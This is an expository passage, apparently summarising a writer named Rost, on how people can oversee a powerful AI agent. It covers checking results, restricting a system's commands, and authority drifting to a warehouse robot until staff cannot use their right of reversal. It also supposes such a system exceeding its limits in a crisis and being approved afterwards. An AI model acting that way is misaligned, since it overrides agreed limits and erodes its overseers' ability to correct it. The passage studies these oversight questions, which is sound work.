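Whether people can judge a powerful agent's work probably depends on the task. People can often check an answer they could not have found. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number can multiply a proposed pair on an ordinary computer. No comparable test exists for a housing policy whose effects will take thirty years to appear. Rost himself suggests limiting such an agent to areas where people can assess its results.

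People can also limit what a system can do without understanding how it thinks. If the warehouse robot has no command for changing orders, the manager is safe from that interference without having to follow the robot's reasoning. But it is difficult to keep the list of commands short. Rost expects people to extend a successful system's authority voluntarily, or to let it exceed its limits in a crisis and approve this afterwards. Staff who see the robot plan good delivery routes might vote to let it set the rota, and later to let it hire and dismiss people. They could keep the right to reverse each vote, but they would find that right very hard to use if nobody left in the warehouse knew how to plan a route or a rota.
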